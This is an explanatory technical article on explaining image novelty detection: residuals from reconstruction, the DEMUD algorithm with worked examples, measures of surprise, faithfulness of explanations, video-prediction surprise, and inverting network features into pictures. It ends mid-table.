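# Explaining what is novel in an image: separating expected from unexpected content and testing the result

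## What a novelty explanation shows

Novelty detection is the task of finding the items in a collection that differ from what came before. A collection of images, such as microscope photographs of insects or the thousands of frames that a rover has sent back from Mars, may be too large to look through, so a detector ranks the images by how unusual they are. Most detectors give no reason for the ranking, and a reviewer who has not seen the whole collection may be unable to tell what is odd about the top image, which could show a new species or a fault in the camera. A novelty explanation is a picture or map that shows which content in an image a model could account for based on earlier images and which it could not.

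*Visualizing Image Content to Explain Novel Image Discovery* (Lee and Wagstaff, 2019) uses a yellow daisy as its main example. The paper's method, DEMUD-VIS, selected the daisy as novel and produced two pictures to go with it. The first shows the daisy as well as the model could rebuild it from the images it had already processed. It looks like a pile of lemons, with nearly the right color but the wrong shape. The second shows what was left over: the dark center of the flower and the fine lines that radiate through its petals. It contains very little yellow because the first picture already accounts for that color.

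A model's reference set consists of the earlier images that define what it expects, meaning the content it can rebuild from them. The set can be tiny. In one of Lee and Wagstaff's daisy explanations, it held two images, because the daisy was the third image the method chose.

Before any comparison, a neural network turns each image into a feature vector, a list of numbers x that stands for the image's content. The model computes the reconstruction x̂, which is its best account of x given the reference set, and subtracts it:

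r = x − x̂

The difference r is the residual, the novel content. The length of the residual is the novelty score:

R(x) = ‖x − x̂‖ = √(r₁² + r₂² + … + rₙ²)

Suppose there are only three features, with invented values: yellowness, a dark center and radial lines. The daisy's vector is (9, 6, 5), and the model's closest match using lemons is (8, 1, 1). The residual is (1, 5, 4) and the score is √42, or about 6.5. Yellowness contributes only 1 of the 42, so it hardly affects the score, even though it is the flower's most obvious feature.

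Real features do not have names like these. The explanations that Lee and Wagstaff found easiest to interpret used 4,096 numbers per image, each the activity of one artificial neuron. They therefore needed another network to turn the reconstruction and the residual back into pictures, a step called inversion.

Subtracting the expected part of an input to find what is new is an older idea than its use in explaining images. *Novelty or Surprise?* (Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre, 2013) describes it in Kohonen's work on associative memory. Kohonen's memory stores a set of vectors and, given a new one, returns the closest vector it can make by combining the stored ones. He called the difference between the two vectors "maximally new" and named a system that extracts it a Novelty Filter.

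The feature vectors in the daisy example come from a convolutional neural network, which passes an image through a stack of layers. The first layers slide small filters across the image, and each filter responds to a certain local pattern, such as an edge at some angle or a patch of one color. Later layers do the same to the output of earlier ones, so they respond to larger and more abstract features, such as a texture or a wheel. Near the end, the network reduces the image to one list of numbers, which other programs can use for tasks the network wasn't trained to do. Lee and Wagstaff used CaffeNet, whose developers had trained it to sort 1.2 million photographs into 1,000 classes. Its design dates from 2012, and newer networks have long since surpassed it. The definitions above hold for any network, but the pictures may look different with another one.

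An autoencoder is another way to produce a reconstruction. One half of the network compresses an image into a short code, the other half rebuilds the image from that code, and training brings the result closer to the original. An autoencoder trained only on the reference set gets good at rebuilding that sort of image and, one hopes, stays bad at rebuilding others. The difference between an image and its reconstruction then serves as the residual, often pixel by pixel. However, a flexible enough autoencoder may rebuild unfamiliar content quite well, leaving little trace of the novelty in the residual. Using raw pixel values can cause a separate problem. When Wagstaff and Lee (2018) ran their own method on them in *Interpretable Discovery in Large Image Data Sets*, the residual marked almost every pixel of the flower as novel.

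### Why a classifier's saliency map is about something else

Most visual explanations in machine learning concern classifiers, which assign an image to one of a fixed list of classes. These explanations are usually saliency maps, overlays that mark the parts of the image that most influenced the decision. If a classifier chose "daisy", the map would probably highlight the petals, including yellow ones, since yellow petals are decent evidence for a daisy. But the map would look the same whether the system had just processed two hundred daisies or none.

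A novelty explanation has to change when the reference set changes. In Wagstaff and Lee's experiment on Mars images, the first picture of the Martian ground was the fifth selection, after a run of close-ups of rover parts, and its novel content was mostly orange. By the nineteenth selection, a side view of the rover's dust-removal tool, orange was expected, and the novel content showed the tool and the tips of its brush.

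Philosophers call this kind of explanation contrastive because it accounts for why one thing happened (the fact) rather than another (the foil). For a classifier, the natural foil is another class, as when explaining why an image was labelled a daisy rather than a sunflower. For a novelty explanation, the foil is what the model has seen before, shown here by the pile of lemons. The residual is hard to interpret without seeing the foil. The daisy's yellow is in the reconstruction, so a reader who saw only the residual, a washed-out flower with a dark middle, might think the daisy lacks yellow.

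Also, a map of locations can't show which property of a marked region is new. The daisy's petals are both yellow, which was known, and finely lined, which was new, but a map would mark the same pixels for either property.

Researchers compute saliency maps for novelty scores as well as class scores. How to interpret a map depends on which score it explains and whether that score relies on a reference set.

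### Three measures of surprise

Barto and colleagues distinguish novelty from surprise, which the everyday use of "novelty" tends to blur. Something is novel if someone has never met it before, and surprising if it goes against an expectation. A neighbor who turns up on a beach abroad is surprising but not novel. The scores in this field fall between the two because, although they measure a mismatch with an expectation, the expectation comes from a store of earlier images. The careful term is model-level surprise, meaning the mismatch between an input and what a model represents as expected. It does not require a person looking at the daisy to feel surprised.

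*A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) compares 18 ways to measure that mismatch and sorts them into three technical groups by how each depends on the observer's beliefs. Each group includes a measure that matters for images.

Reconstruction error, the R(x) above, requires the least information from the model. It measures how far the image is from the model's single best guess and doesn't account for the confidence of that guess.

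Negative log-likelihood, also called surprisal, uses a full probability distribution over possible observations:

surprisal(x) = −log P(x)

An improbable image gets a high value. In one special case the two measures rank all images identically. If P is a Gaussian (a bell curve in many dimensions) centered on x̂, with the same variance σ² for every feature and no correlations between them, then

−log P(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² / 2σ² + a constant

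and a larger error always means a larger surprisal. The agreement breaks down when features vary by different amounts. Say that brightness typically strays 4 units from its average in a set of insect photographs, while the marking on the insect's back strays only 1. One photograph is off by 4 in brightness and another is off by 4 in the marking. Both have a reconstruction error of 4. Their surprisals differ a lot, because the brightness deviation adds 4²/(2 × 4²) = 0.5 and the marking adds 4²/(2 × 1²) = 8. An explanation based on plain reconstruction error can therefore give a lot of room to a feature that varies all the time anyway.

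Bayesian surprise starts from another idea altogether. Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, propose that data are surprising to the extent that they change an observer's beliefs. The observer begins with a prior probability P(M) for each candidate model M of the world. After data D arrive, Bayes' theorem gives the updated probability P(M|D). Surprise is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another, between the beliefs after and the beliefs before:

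S(D) = ∫ P(M|D) log ( P(M|D) / P(M) ) dM

Itti and Baldi call the unit of surprise a "wow" when logarithms are in base 2. One wow corresponds to a doubling of a model's probability.

A small calculation shows how far this can depart from surprisal. Take two candidate models, each with prior probability ½. An observation with a probability of 0.001 under both of them has a surprisal of about 10 bits, which is high, but it favors neither model. The beliefs stay where they were and the Bayesian surprise is zero. Now take an observation with probability 0.5 under the first model and 0.05 under the second. Its surprisal is only 1.9 bits, yet it lifts the first model from 50% to 91%, which comes to 0.56 wows. (The order inside the divergence matters. Modirshanechi and colleagues put the earlier beliefs first, and on their definition the same observation scores 0.80.)

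Television static is the standard illustration of the difference between surprisal and Bayesian surprise. Each frame is a random pattern that will almost never recur, so surprisal stays high. Bayesian surprise fades because the viewer's beliefs soon settle. Reconstruction error on raw pixels would also stay high, since no frame of static helps a model reconstruct the next one. A detector based on that error could keep flagging noise to its user indefinitely.

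Itti and Baldi also have some evidence that their measure tracks human attention. They recorded 10,192 eye movements from eight people watching short video clips. Of these, 72% went to places with above-average computed surprise, rising to 84% where all four viewers of a clip looked at the same spot. Their measure predicted gaze nearly 20% better than the next best one, which was based on local outliers. This is decent support for Bayesian surprise as an account of where people look in moving scenes, but weaker support for using it to explain still images, because the measure covered only simple properties such as color, orientation and motion, and the viewers never had to say what was new.

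Squared reconstruction error is a sum with one term per feature, so each term gives that feature's contribution to the score. This is a practical advantage for explanation and probably accounts for much of the measure's appeal. Bayesian surprise measures a change in beliefs about models and has no separate values for parts of an image. Itti and Baldi produced a map by computing it separately for small patches.

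### Faithful, correct or helpful

When a method marks part of an image as new, researchers can test that explanation in three ways. They can test its faithfulness, which is whether the marked part really drove the model's score. They can check whether the marked part is actually what is new about the image. Or they can test its usefulness, which is whether people who see the explanation judge the image better. These tests are easy to confuse, and a good result on one doesn't guarantee a good result on the others.

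*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) includes an example image of a piece of wood with a liquid stain, which is the true anomaly. The detector uses kernel density estimation, which roughly means that it scores an image by how few reference images lie close to it. A pixel-by-pixel explanation of the score puts the weight on the vertical grain that runs through the whole picture and misses the stain. If the map is right about the detector, it is a faithful explanation, but it is wrong about what is new in this piece of wood. An inspector using it to find damage would look in the wrong place, while an engineer would learn that the detector works for a bad reason and needs fixing.

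The review calls this a "Clever Hans" effect, after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its master's reactions. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020) found the effect to be widespread among anomaly detectors. They attribute it mostly to the structure of the models, which keeps the detectors from picking up the relevant features even with vast amounts of data. A larger reference set therefore may not fix it.

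What counts as novel is not always clear. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) describes a detector that learned to treat horses as anomalies among other photographs. Its heatmaps highlighted a watermark in the lower left corner of some of the horse pictures more strongly than the horses themselves. The watermark did help to set those pictures apart, and the model had no information about which differences mattered to users. For anyone who wants to find horses, though, the result is a mistake. The Mars images raise the same issue. Wagstaff and Lee's method selected a sensor on the rover once when it was clean and again when it was covered in dust, 772 Martian days later. The second image contains nothing new by class label, but a scientist who studies how dust settles on Mars would be interested in it because of the dust.

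The daisy explanation is faithful up to a point. The residual is exactly what the novelty score measures, so as a list of numbers it represents the score accurately. But the picture of the residual is produced by the inversion network, which Lee and Wagstaff report sometimes returned blank or unreadable images for residuals. Someone who sees a dark center in the picture is therefore relying on that network as well as the detector.

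Testing whether explanations are useful requires people, and the explanations do not always help them recognize what is new. Lee and Wagstaff showed volunteers a series of yellow images, and the explanations made the volunteers less likely to call three of the images new, even though each of the three showed a class that had not appeared before.

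## Modelling what has been seen and selecting what is new

Lee and Wagstaff used DEMUD (Discovery via Eigenbasis Modeling of Uninteresting Data) to pick the daisy out of several hundred yellow pictures before drawing its explanation. Wagstaff, Lanza and colleagues (2013), in *Guiding Scientific Discovery with Explanations using DEMUD*, built the algorithm for planetary scientists who had more measurements than they could look through. It works on any list of numbers, and its first tests used chemical measurements and spectra, not photographs.

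Here, "uninteresting" means anything the reviewer has already seen, and can also include things the reviewer knew beforehand, such as a familiar instrument fault. Even a finding of great scientific importance becomes uninteresting in this sense once the reviewer has seen it.

### One round of the algorithm

DEMUD divides the data into items it has shown to the reviewer and items it hasn't. Each round goes like this:

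1. Model the shown items. DEMUD computes their mean, m, and applies singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard piece of linear algebra that finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. It keeps the top k directions, called components, as the columns of a matrix U.
2. Reconstruct each remaining item x from the mean and the components: x̂ = UUᵀ(x − m) + m.
3. Score each remaining item by its reconstruction error: R(x) = ‖x − (UUᵀ(x − m) + m)‖.
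4. Show the reviewer the item with the highest score, along with its residual, x − x̂, as the explanation.
5. Move that item to the shown group, update m and U, and start again.

The formula in step 2 is easiest to read from right to left. Subtracting m leaves the item's deviation from the average. Multiplying by Uᵀ gives k numbers, which measure how far that deviation extends along each component. Multiplying by U turns those numbers back into a full feature vector. The residual is the part of the deviation that these two multiplications lose because it doesn't lie along any component.

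The published algorithm runs for as long as "patience remains", so the reviewer decides when to stop. Nobody has to label anything in between.

Updating the mean is simple. If n items went into the old mean, the new one is

m′ = (n/(n + 1)) m + (1/(n + 1)) x′

where x′ is the item DEMUD has just shown. The components are more work. The 2013 paper uses an incremental SVD, which adjusts the old U using the new item and the shift in the mean, and so avoids decomposing all the shown items again. The public code, *DEMUD* by Wagstaff, Bedell and Lee, recomputes the full decomposition by default and offers the incremental version for long runs.

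### A worked example

Suppose each image has three features: yellow, round and dark center. The reviewer has seen two pieces of fruit, (8, 6, 0) and (6, 8, 0). Their mean is m = (7, 7, 0), and they deviate from it by (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0). All the variation lies along one direction, so a single component captures it:

U = (1, −1, 0)/√2

In this tiny world, things get less round as they get yellower, and they never have a dark center.

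A daisy, (9, 5, 4), deviates from the mean by (2, −2, 4). The component accounts for (2, −2, 0) of that, so the reconstruction is (9, 5, 0). The residual is (0, 0, 4), which contains only the dark center, and the score is 4. The daisy is also yellower and less round than either fruit, but neither difference appears in the residual because the two properties changed together in the way the component describes.

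A rival image, (7, 5, 1), deviates from the average by (0, −2, 1). Its reconstruction is (8, 6, 0), so its residual is (−1, −1, 1) and its score is √3, or about 1.73. DEMUD therefore shows the daisy first. The rival's yellowness is exactly average, but its residual for yellowness is −1 because, judging by the fruit, something this far from round should be yellower. A residual compares each feature with what the other features imply, so a reader who expects a comparison with the average could easily misread it.

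The collection also contains a second daisy, (8, 6, 4). It initially scores 4, the same as the first, and we can suppose DEMUD breaks the tie by selecting the first. After the update, the mean is about (7.67, 6.33, 1.33), and the model's two components cover both the trade-off between yellow and round and the dark center. The model now reconstructs the second daisy perfectly, so its score drops to 0. DEMUD would select the rival next, with a score of 1.41. The rival itself hasn't changed, but its residual is now (−1, −1, 0), which no longer includes the dark center.

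The model in the example also misses some novel items. An item at (14, 0, 0) would be twice as yellow as the average fruit and not round at all, yet it would score zero even before the first daisy was shown, because it lies on the same line as the two pieces of fruit. Under a linear model, every point on the line or plane through the shown items counts as expected, however far it is from them.

### How many components, and where to start

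If k is too small, familiar content stays in the residual. With only one component after the update, the second daisy would still score 1.45, almost as much as the rival's 1.53, and a reviewer could keep being shown daisies. If k is too large, the model can rebuild anything, including new content.

For their images, Lee and Wagstaff set k to its maximum, the smaller of the number of items and the number of features. They wanted the best possible reconstructions, so that anything left over would really be new. This is reasonable with 4,096 features per image, because n shown items vary in at most n − 1 directions and a few dozen pictures leave most of the space uncovered. It would fail on data with nine features, because ten items would normally be enough to cover all nine directions and every remaining item would score zero. Wagstaff, Bedell and Lee's code also lets the user specify a share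 of the variance instead, and then calculates k from it.

The first selection needs a separate rule because there is no model until the reviewer has seen something. Wagstaff and colleagues fit an SVD to the entire data set, show the item that fits it worst, and then discard that model. Lee and Wagstaff did the same. The public code takes the first item in the file by default, but can also pick one at random.

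The starting rule changes what the early explanations mean. With the full-data start, the first residual measures how an item differs from the whole collection. The second residual measures only how an item differs from the one item already shown, because SVD finds no variation in a single item and the reconstruction is basically that item.

### Glass fragments and a Martian mineral

This affects how to read the 2013 paper's results on glass. The data set gives the refractive index and the content of eight elements for 214 glass fragments of six types, from building windows to headlamps. With k = 2, DEMUD needed 8 selections to find at least one fragment of every type. The best earlier method, CLOVER, needed 15 and also required a person to label each selection before it could continue. One small data set is weak evidence for ranking methods, but the residuals are worth examining.

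The second selection was a piece of window glass made without the float process, in which molten glass spreads out on liquid metal. Wagstaff and colleagues give these residuals for it, in percentage points except for the refractive index:

| Feature | Residual |
|---|---|
| Calcium | +9.20 |
| Potassium | −6.10 |
| Aluminum | −2.00 |
| Sodium | −0.72 |
| Silicon | −0.32 |
| Iron | +0.24 |
| Magnesium, barium and refractive index | 0 |

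The fragment has much more calcium and much less potassium than the model predicted. But the model had been built from only one fragment, a piece of container glass that DEMUD had picked partly because its potassium was 5.40 points higher than the full-data model predicted. The potassium difference of −6.10 therefore reflects how unusual the container glass was at least as much as anything about window glass. It does not show that window glass is unusually low in potassium.

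The refractive index contributes almost nothing to the score, even if a forensic scientist would find it informative. Its residual never exceeds 0.005 in any of the six explanations in the paper, because refractive indices differ by thousandths while the elements differ by whole percentage points. The public code treats all features equally by default but offers ways to weight them.

The search for magnesite on Mars is closer to DEMUD's intended use. Magnesite is a carbonate mineral that forms in the presence of water. The data came from CRISM, an instrument that orbits Mars and records how much infrared light the ground reflects at different wavelengths. Wagstaff and colleagues divided one scene into 26,500 small, fairly uniform patches of ground, each with a spectrum of 230 values. Only 18 patches were magnesite.

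DEMUD usually reached the first magnesite spectrum in about 5 selections. Random selection took 1,472, close to the roughly 1,395 expected by chance. Ranking the spectra by their distance from the average took 7,227, far worse than chance. This suggests that magnesite isn't an extreme spectrum overall and stands out only at a few wavelengths.

The comparison that says most about reference sets is with a static SVD. It uses the same scoring formula, but the model comes from all 26,500 spectra and never changes. With k = 3, magnesite was its 13th selection, and the residuals were small at every wavelength that a geologist would check. The spectrum ranked quite high, but the explanation gave no clue as to why. DEMUD's explanation, also with k = 3, had large residuals at 2.3 and 2.5 micrometers, where magnesite has its characteristic dips. The residual was small at 1.9 micrometers, where spectra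 throughout the scene have a dip, and four selections had been enough for the model to absorb it. (DEMUD's residuals were also large between 1.5 and 1.8 micrometers, due to overall brightness, so the reader needs some geology to know which ones to ignore.)

The static model had so little left over because its components describe the variation in the whole scene, including the magnesite and every mineral that resembles it in some respect. By mixing these components, the model can reproduce a magnesite spectrum fairly well, including its dips. I doubt that the 18 magnesite spectra caused this by themselves, since they are less than a tenth of a percent of the data and could have little influence on the components. Other minerals with features at similar wavelengths were probably the main cause, but Wagstaff and colleagues didn't test the two causes separately.

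The static SVD did win once. With k = 2, magnesite was its second selection. Both methods begin with the same item, so the full-data model had magnesite as runner-up from the outset, and DEMUD discarded that ranking after one pick. Two components were presumably too crude to copy the magnesite spectrum. But nobody searching for an unknown mineral could know that 2 was the right number, and the penalty for guessing wrong was steep. With k = 8 the static SVD needed 209 selections and DEMUD needed 9. (With k = 1, every method took more than 500.)

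Updating the model also reduces repetition. Wagstaff and colleagues asked a scientist to rate the novelty of the first 20 laboratory spectra selected by each of four methods, without saying which method had selected which spectra. DEMUD received the most top ratings, while most selections by the static SVD and the distance ranking got low ratings. But random selection came a close second, so DEMUD's main advantage over it on these data was its explanations, which also helped the same scientist classify the spectra.

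### What each reference set makes "novel" mean

DEMUD treats content as novel if the reviewer hasn't been shown anything like it yet. This definition suits exploration, and it assumes that the reviewer has taken in everything shown so far. It would be a poor fit for a factory, where an inspector who has seen one cracked bolt still wants to know about the next one, which DEMUD would no longer count as novel.

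Inspection systems therefore tend to use a fixed set of normal images. If the two pieces of fruit remain the whole reference set, the second daisy scores 4, and so does the thousandth one like it. "Novel" then means unlike what someone has declared normal, but this includes harmless changes. If the factory installs a new lamp, every bolt may look abnormal until someone collects new reference images.

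Another way to use a set of normal images is to cut them into small patches and store a feature vector for each. The system then compares every patch of a new image with the most similar stored patch, and the distances can serve as a map of the image. Because the system never mixes stored vectors, it can detect novelty that the linear model misses. The item at (14, 0, 0), which scored zero above, is about 8.5 away from the nearest fruit. "Novel" here means that some patch is unlike any single stored patch. Familiar patches in a new arrangement, such as a clock face with the 3 and the 9 swapped, can go undetected if the features hold little information about position.

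All of these methods depend on the reference set not already containing the novelty. If the first daisy is included in the "normal" images by mistake, the linear model with two components gives the second daisy a score of 0 instead of 4. A nearest-match memory that treats each feature vector as one patch gives it 1.41, the distance between the two daisies.

A larger reference set makes an SVD less sensitive to a stray daisy. One among a thousand pieces of fruit barely affects the main components, so other daisies still stand out unless k is high enough to give the stray one its own component. In a nearest-match memory, one stray daisy hides others like it however many good images surround it. With either model, the reviewer gets no warning when a novelty is hidden, because its score is low and its residual almost empty, as for an ordinary image. The static SVD's flat residuals for magnesite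 illustrate roughly this problem, since its reference set contained the spectra it was supposed to find.

### Surprise in video prediction

In a video, the preceding frames can supply the expectation. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, measured surprise this way with V-JEPA, a network from Meta. V-JEPA learns by filling in hidden parts of videos, and what it predicts is the feature vectors of those parts, not their pixels. To measure surprise at time t, Garrido and colleagues give it C frames and have it predict the features of the next M:

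Sₜ = ‖p(f(C frames seen)) − g(M frames that followed)‖₁

Here f turns the frames seen into features, p makes the prediction, and g computes the features of what actually happened by processing the whole clip and keeping the part for the later frames. The subscript 1 means the absolute differences are summed. This is reconstruction error again, with a prediction in place of x̂.

The researchers tested V-JEPA with a method from research on infants. The network gets two nearly identical videos, one of which shows something impossible, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out. It passes if its surprise is higher for the impossible video. V-JEPA passed on 98% of pairs in a benchmark called IntPhys, and on 66% and 62% in two others, where guessing gives 50%. A network that predicts pixels did only slightly better than untrained ones. V-JEPA's scores are somewhat inflated because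 the researchers chose the number of context frames that worked best for each type of event, though they report that using one setting throughout made little difference.

This approach uses two reference sets. The training videos show how objects generally behave, and the last few frames show this particular scene. "Novel" then means that the scene didn't continue the way such scenes usually do. Nothing in the ball video is novel in DEMUD's sense, since the ball and the screen were both there from the start. Even an ordinary object produces a spike in surprise when it enters from the side, because the earlier frames gave no sign of it. On IntPhys, Garrido and colleagues filtered out such spikes by computing surprise with several context lengths and keeping the lowest value.

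V-JEPA's high score on IntPhys did not carry over to harder scenes. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark with realistic lighting, moving cameras and longer periods in which objects are out of view. V-JEPA scored 98.3% on IntPhys but only 53.75% on IntPhys 2. Its successor, V-JEPA 2, scored 57.5% on the new benchmark, compared with 96.4% for people. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (Su, LeGris and colleagues, 2025) reported scores between 50% and 54% for four models, trained on anywhere from a few hundred to over a million hours of video. In the pairs plotted in the paper, surprise rose and fell in nearly the same way in the possible and the impossible video, so a tiny difference in average surprise decided the result.

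Cruder violations are easier to detect. *LeWorldModel* (2026) found that its model's surprise scores in three simple simulated environments were consistently higher when an object jumped to a random place than when it didn't.

High prediction error can also have causes unrelated to physics. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, rendered a ball falling toward either a solid platform or an opening. For each, they made one video where the ball stops at the height of the platform and one where it keeps falling. The ball should stop only if there is a platform. V-JEPA 2 had a higher average error for stopping in both cases, so when there was a platform, its average error was lower for the impossible event than for the possible one. Perhaps a sudden stop is harder to predict than a steady fall. This preprint tests only one model,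 so the result shouldn't carry too much weight, but the design is a good way to separate physical surprise from difficulty of prediction.

A model can also reach a correct verdict from the wrong part of the video. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, marked where and when each violation becomes visible and computed surprise for only those places and times. For a V-JEPA model trained on footage from young children's head cameras, this local verdict differed from the verdict for the full predicted frames on 43 of 150 pairs, or 28.7%. In 19 of those, the overall verdict was right and the local one was wrong. The model was at an early stage of training and got fewer than half the pairs right by either measure, so much of the disagreement could be noise. By the end of training, the two verdicts agreed on about 89% of pairs.

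Finally, a system that judges novelty from the last few seconds of video can mistake something it saw earlier for something new. *Cambrian-S* (2025) describes a system that uses prediction error to divide long videos into events, which helps it count the objects in a series of rooms. *Solving Spatial Supersensing Without Spatial Supersensing* (2025) tested it by playing the same clip several times in a row. Repeating the clip doesn't change the number of distinct objects, but the system's accuracy fell from 42% to 0% after five repeats. Apparently the system treats the jump back to the first room as a new event, because it doesn't follow from the last frames, and then counts the same objects again. A reference set like DEMUD's, which keeps everything it has already shown, would have given the repeated rooms a low novelty score.

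## Choosing image features and turning them back into pictures

The most obvious way to represent a photograph for DEMUD is by its pixel values. A color image of 227 by 227 pixels, the size CaffeNet takes, has about 155,000 of them. Wagstaff and Lee tried this and found it too sensitive to small changes in position and lighting. Moving the camera slightly to one side can change nearly every value even though nothing in the scene is new.

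Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016), in *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*, use black and white stripes to illustrate the problem with pixel distance. Shifting the stripes sideways by one stripe width swaps black and white at every pixel. With black as 0 and white as 1, every pixel is off by 1. A plain gray image is off by only 0.5 at every pixel, so its pixel distance from the original is half that of the shifted stripes, even though a person would see the shifted stripes as more similar. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018) compared measures of image similarity with people's judgments of which images look alike. Distances between features inside neural networks agreed with people far better than pixel distances did, whether or not the networks had learned from labeled images.

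Lee and Wagstaff compared pixels with two other kinds of features. SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform) is a hand-designed method from 2004 that finds distinctive points in an image and describes the pattern of brightness around each one. Lee and Wagstaff grouped similar points from the whole data set, then described each image by how many of its points fell into each group. The resulting 3 to 20 numbers per image contain no information about color or where the points were, and there is no obvious way to turn them back into a picture.

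The other features came from the last three layers of CaffeNet, fc6, fc7 and fc8. These layers are fully connected, meaning each neuron takes input from every neuron in the layer before. Layers fc6 and fc7 each give 4,096 numbers, and fc8 gives 1,000, one for each class that CaffeNet learned to recognize. Since fc6 comes directly after the convolutional layers, it retains more of what the image looks like, while fc8 is closer to classifying what the image shows.

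### How quickly new classes turn up

To compare the features, Lee and Wagstaff measured how soon DEMUD selected an example of each class in a data set. DEMUD had no access to the class labels, which they used only for scoring. If Cᵢ is the number of different classes among the first i selections, and the data set has c classes, the normalized discovery area for t selections is

nAUCₜ = 100 × (C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₜ) / (1 + 2 + … + c + c(t − c))

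The denominator is the highest possible total, reached when every selection adds a new class until none are left. Suppose there are three classes, and DEMUD finds them at selections 1, 2 and 5. The running counts are 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3, which add up to 10. The counts for a perfect run would be 1, 2, 3, 3 and 3, which add up to 12, so the score is 100 × 10/12, or 83.3.

The table gives DEMUD's scores with each kind of feature, along with the average of 1,000 runs of random selection. The number of selections differs between data sets, so scores are comparable only within a column.

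| Features | ImageNet, balanced (t = 70) | ImageNet, imbalanced (t = 300) | ImageNet, yellow objects (t = 36) | Mars (t = 300) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fc6 | 86.36 | 69.09 | 89.84 | 91.51 |
| fc7 | 87.93 | 72.32 | 84.13 | 92.56 |
| fc8 | 94.13 | 84.08 | 93.33 | 93.75 |
| SIFT | 64.79 | 70.64 | 89.52 | 50.83 |
| Pixels | 81.16 | 69.38 | 61.27 | 69.32 |
| Random selection | 83.06 | 63.46 | 79.19 | 75.97 |

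The balanced set has 20 classes with 50 images each, and random selection does well on it. Converting the scores back into classes gives an average, over the 70 selections, of 14.4 classes found by random selection, 14.9 by fc6, 16.3 by fc8 and 17.3 by a perfect run. The advantage of fc6 over random selection is therefore about half a class. Its advantage is much larger on Mars, with 22.0 classes against 18.2 for random selection.

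In the imbalanced set, ten of the 20 classes have only one image each. DEMUD with fc8 was the only method to find all 20 classes within 300 selections, while random selection found 16. Lee and Wagstaff say that DEMUD did better with network features than with other features on this set, but their table shows fc6 slightly behind both pixels and SIFT.

All the ImageNet results are biased in CaffeNet's favor, because Lee and Wagstaff took the images from the set it was trained on. The Mars rover's images are a fairer test. CaffeNet has no suitable classes for them, and most often labels the Martian ground "sand viper" or "nematode" and the rover's wheels "waffle iron", but its features still separated the Mars classes well. The ranking of the layers is less certain on these images, since fc7 scored 92.75 and fc8 only 91.14 in Wagstaff and Lee's 2018 experiments, which used 50 components.

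The layers differed most on microscope photographs of stonefly larvae, which come in nine types that even experts find hard to tell apart. DEMUD scored 95.37 with fc8 and 67.59 with fc6. Random selection would score about 89 if the nine types were equally common. They are not, but fc6 was still clearly a poor choice for finding new types.

SIFT's low scores may be due more to DEMUD's settings than to SIFT itself. Lee and Wagstaff used the maximum number of components, which suits long feature vectors but not short ones. The best SIFT run on balanced ImageNet had 5 numbers per image, so DEMUD would normally give every remaining image a score of zero after six selections. On the Mars data, with 20 numbers per image, this would happen after about 21 of the 300 selections.

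The same setting would severely weaken the static SVD that they also tested, because a model with the maximum number of components can exactly rebuild every image it was fitted to, which leaves only rounding errors to rank. Its Mars score with fc8 was 47.17, compared with 70.28 in the 2018 experiments with 50 components. Comparisons with pixels and random selection are therefore more informative.

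Layer fc8 was the best at finding new classes on every data set in the 2019 paper, but its pictures were the hardest to read. Lee and Wagstaff compared the third selection from the yellow images for each layer. The selection was a school bus with fc6 and the daisy with fc7, and both explanations made sense. With fc8 it was a field of rapeseed, but the reconstruction looked like a badly deformed school bus and the residual was a blur. They used fc6 for the rest of their examples. They judged readability by eye, but their finding fits the general pattern that later layers discard more of an image's appearance.

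Selecting images with fc8 and explaining them with fc6 could easily give the wrong reason for the selection. The pictures would be readable, but they would show differences in features that were not used to select the images.

### Three ways to invert a feature vector

Inversion has no single correct answer, because a network gives nearly the same feature vector to many different images. Lee and Wagstaff considered three methods.

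Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, search for a suitable image directly. They start from random noise and use gradient descent, which changes the pixels a little at a time, to reduce

‖Φ(y) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖² + λR(y)

y is the current image, Φ(y) is its feature vector and Φ₀ is the vector to invert. The term R(y) penalizes extreme pixel values and abrupt changes between neighboring pixels, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. With a much weaker penalty, the search still finds images that match the features closely, but they look little like natural images. With the stronger penalty, the search reproduces fine textures well but doesn't reliably recover positions. For example, inverting the fc8 features of a flamingo photograph produced an image with several copies of the bird or its parts at different places and sizes.

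Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, instead trained a second network to predict the image from its features. It is called an up-convolutional network because it starts with the feature vector and repeatedly doubles the size of its output until it has a full picture. Training minimized the squared pixel error over a large set of photographs. The best possible answer under that rule is an average:

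f(φ) = E[image | features = φ]

The network is trained to predict the average of all natural images that could have produced the features φ. If the features don't fix an edge's exact position, the edge is smeared in the average. The pictures are therefore blurry, although colors and rough positions are mostly right. Once trained, the network takes about 5 milliseconds per image, compared with 6 seconds for gradient descent. Wagstaff and Lee used it in 2018.

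In their 2016 paper, Dosovitskiy and Brox changed what the network is trained to do. The new training loss has three parts:

loss = λ₁ × feature loss + λ₂ × adversarial loss + λ₃ × pixel loss

The feature loss is the distance between the features that a network such as AlexNet (or its near copy, CaffeNet) computes for the decoded picture and for the original. The adversarial loss uses another network, which learns to tell decoded pictures from real photographs. Training pushes the decoder toward pictures that that network classifies as real. The pixel loss is still the squared error between the decoded picture and the original.

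Dosovitskiy and Brox tested the method without some of these parts. With the pixel loss alone, pictures were blurry. Adding only the adversarial loss made them sharp, but they showed different objects from the original. Without the adversarial loss the pictures were very noisy, and without the pixel loss they were good but had flaws at the borders.

They also measured two kinds of error for pictures decoded from fc6. Pixel error is how far the picture is from the original image. Feature error is how far the picture's features are from the original's. In both cases, 100% is the average distance between two unrelated images.

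| Method | Pixel error | Feature error |
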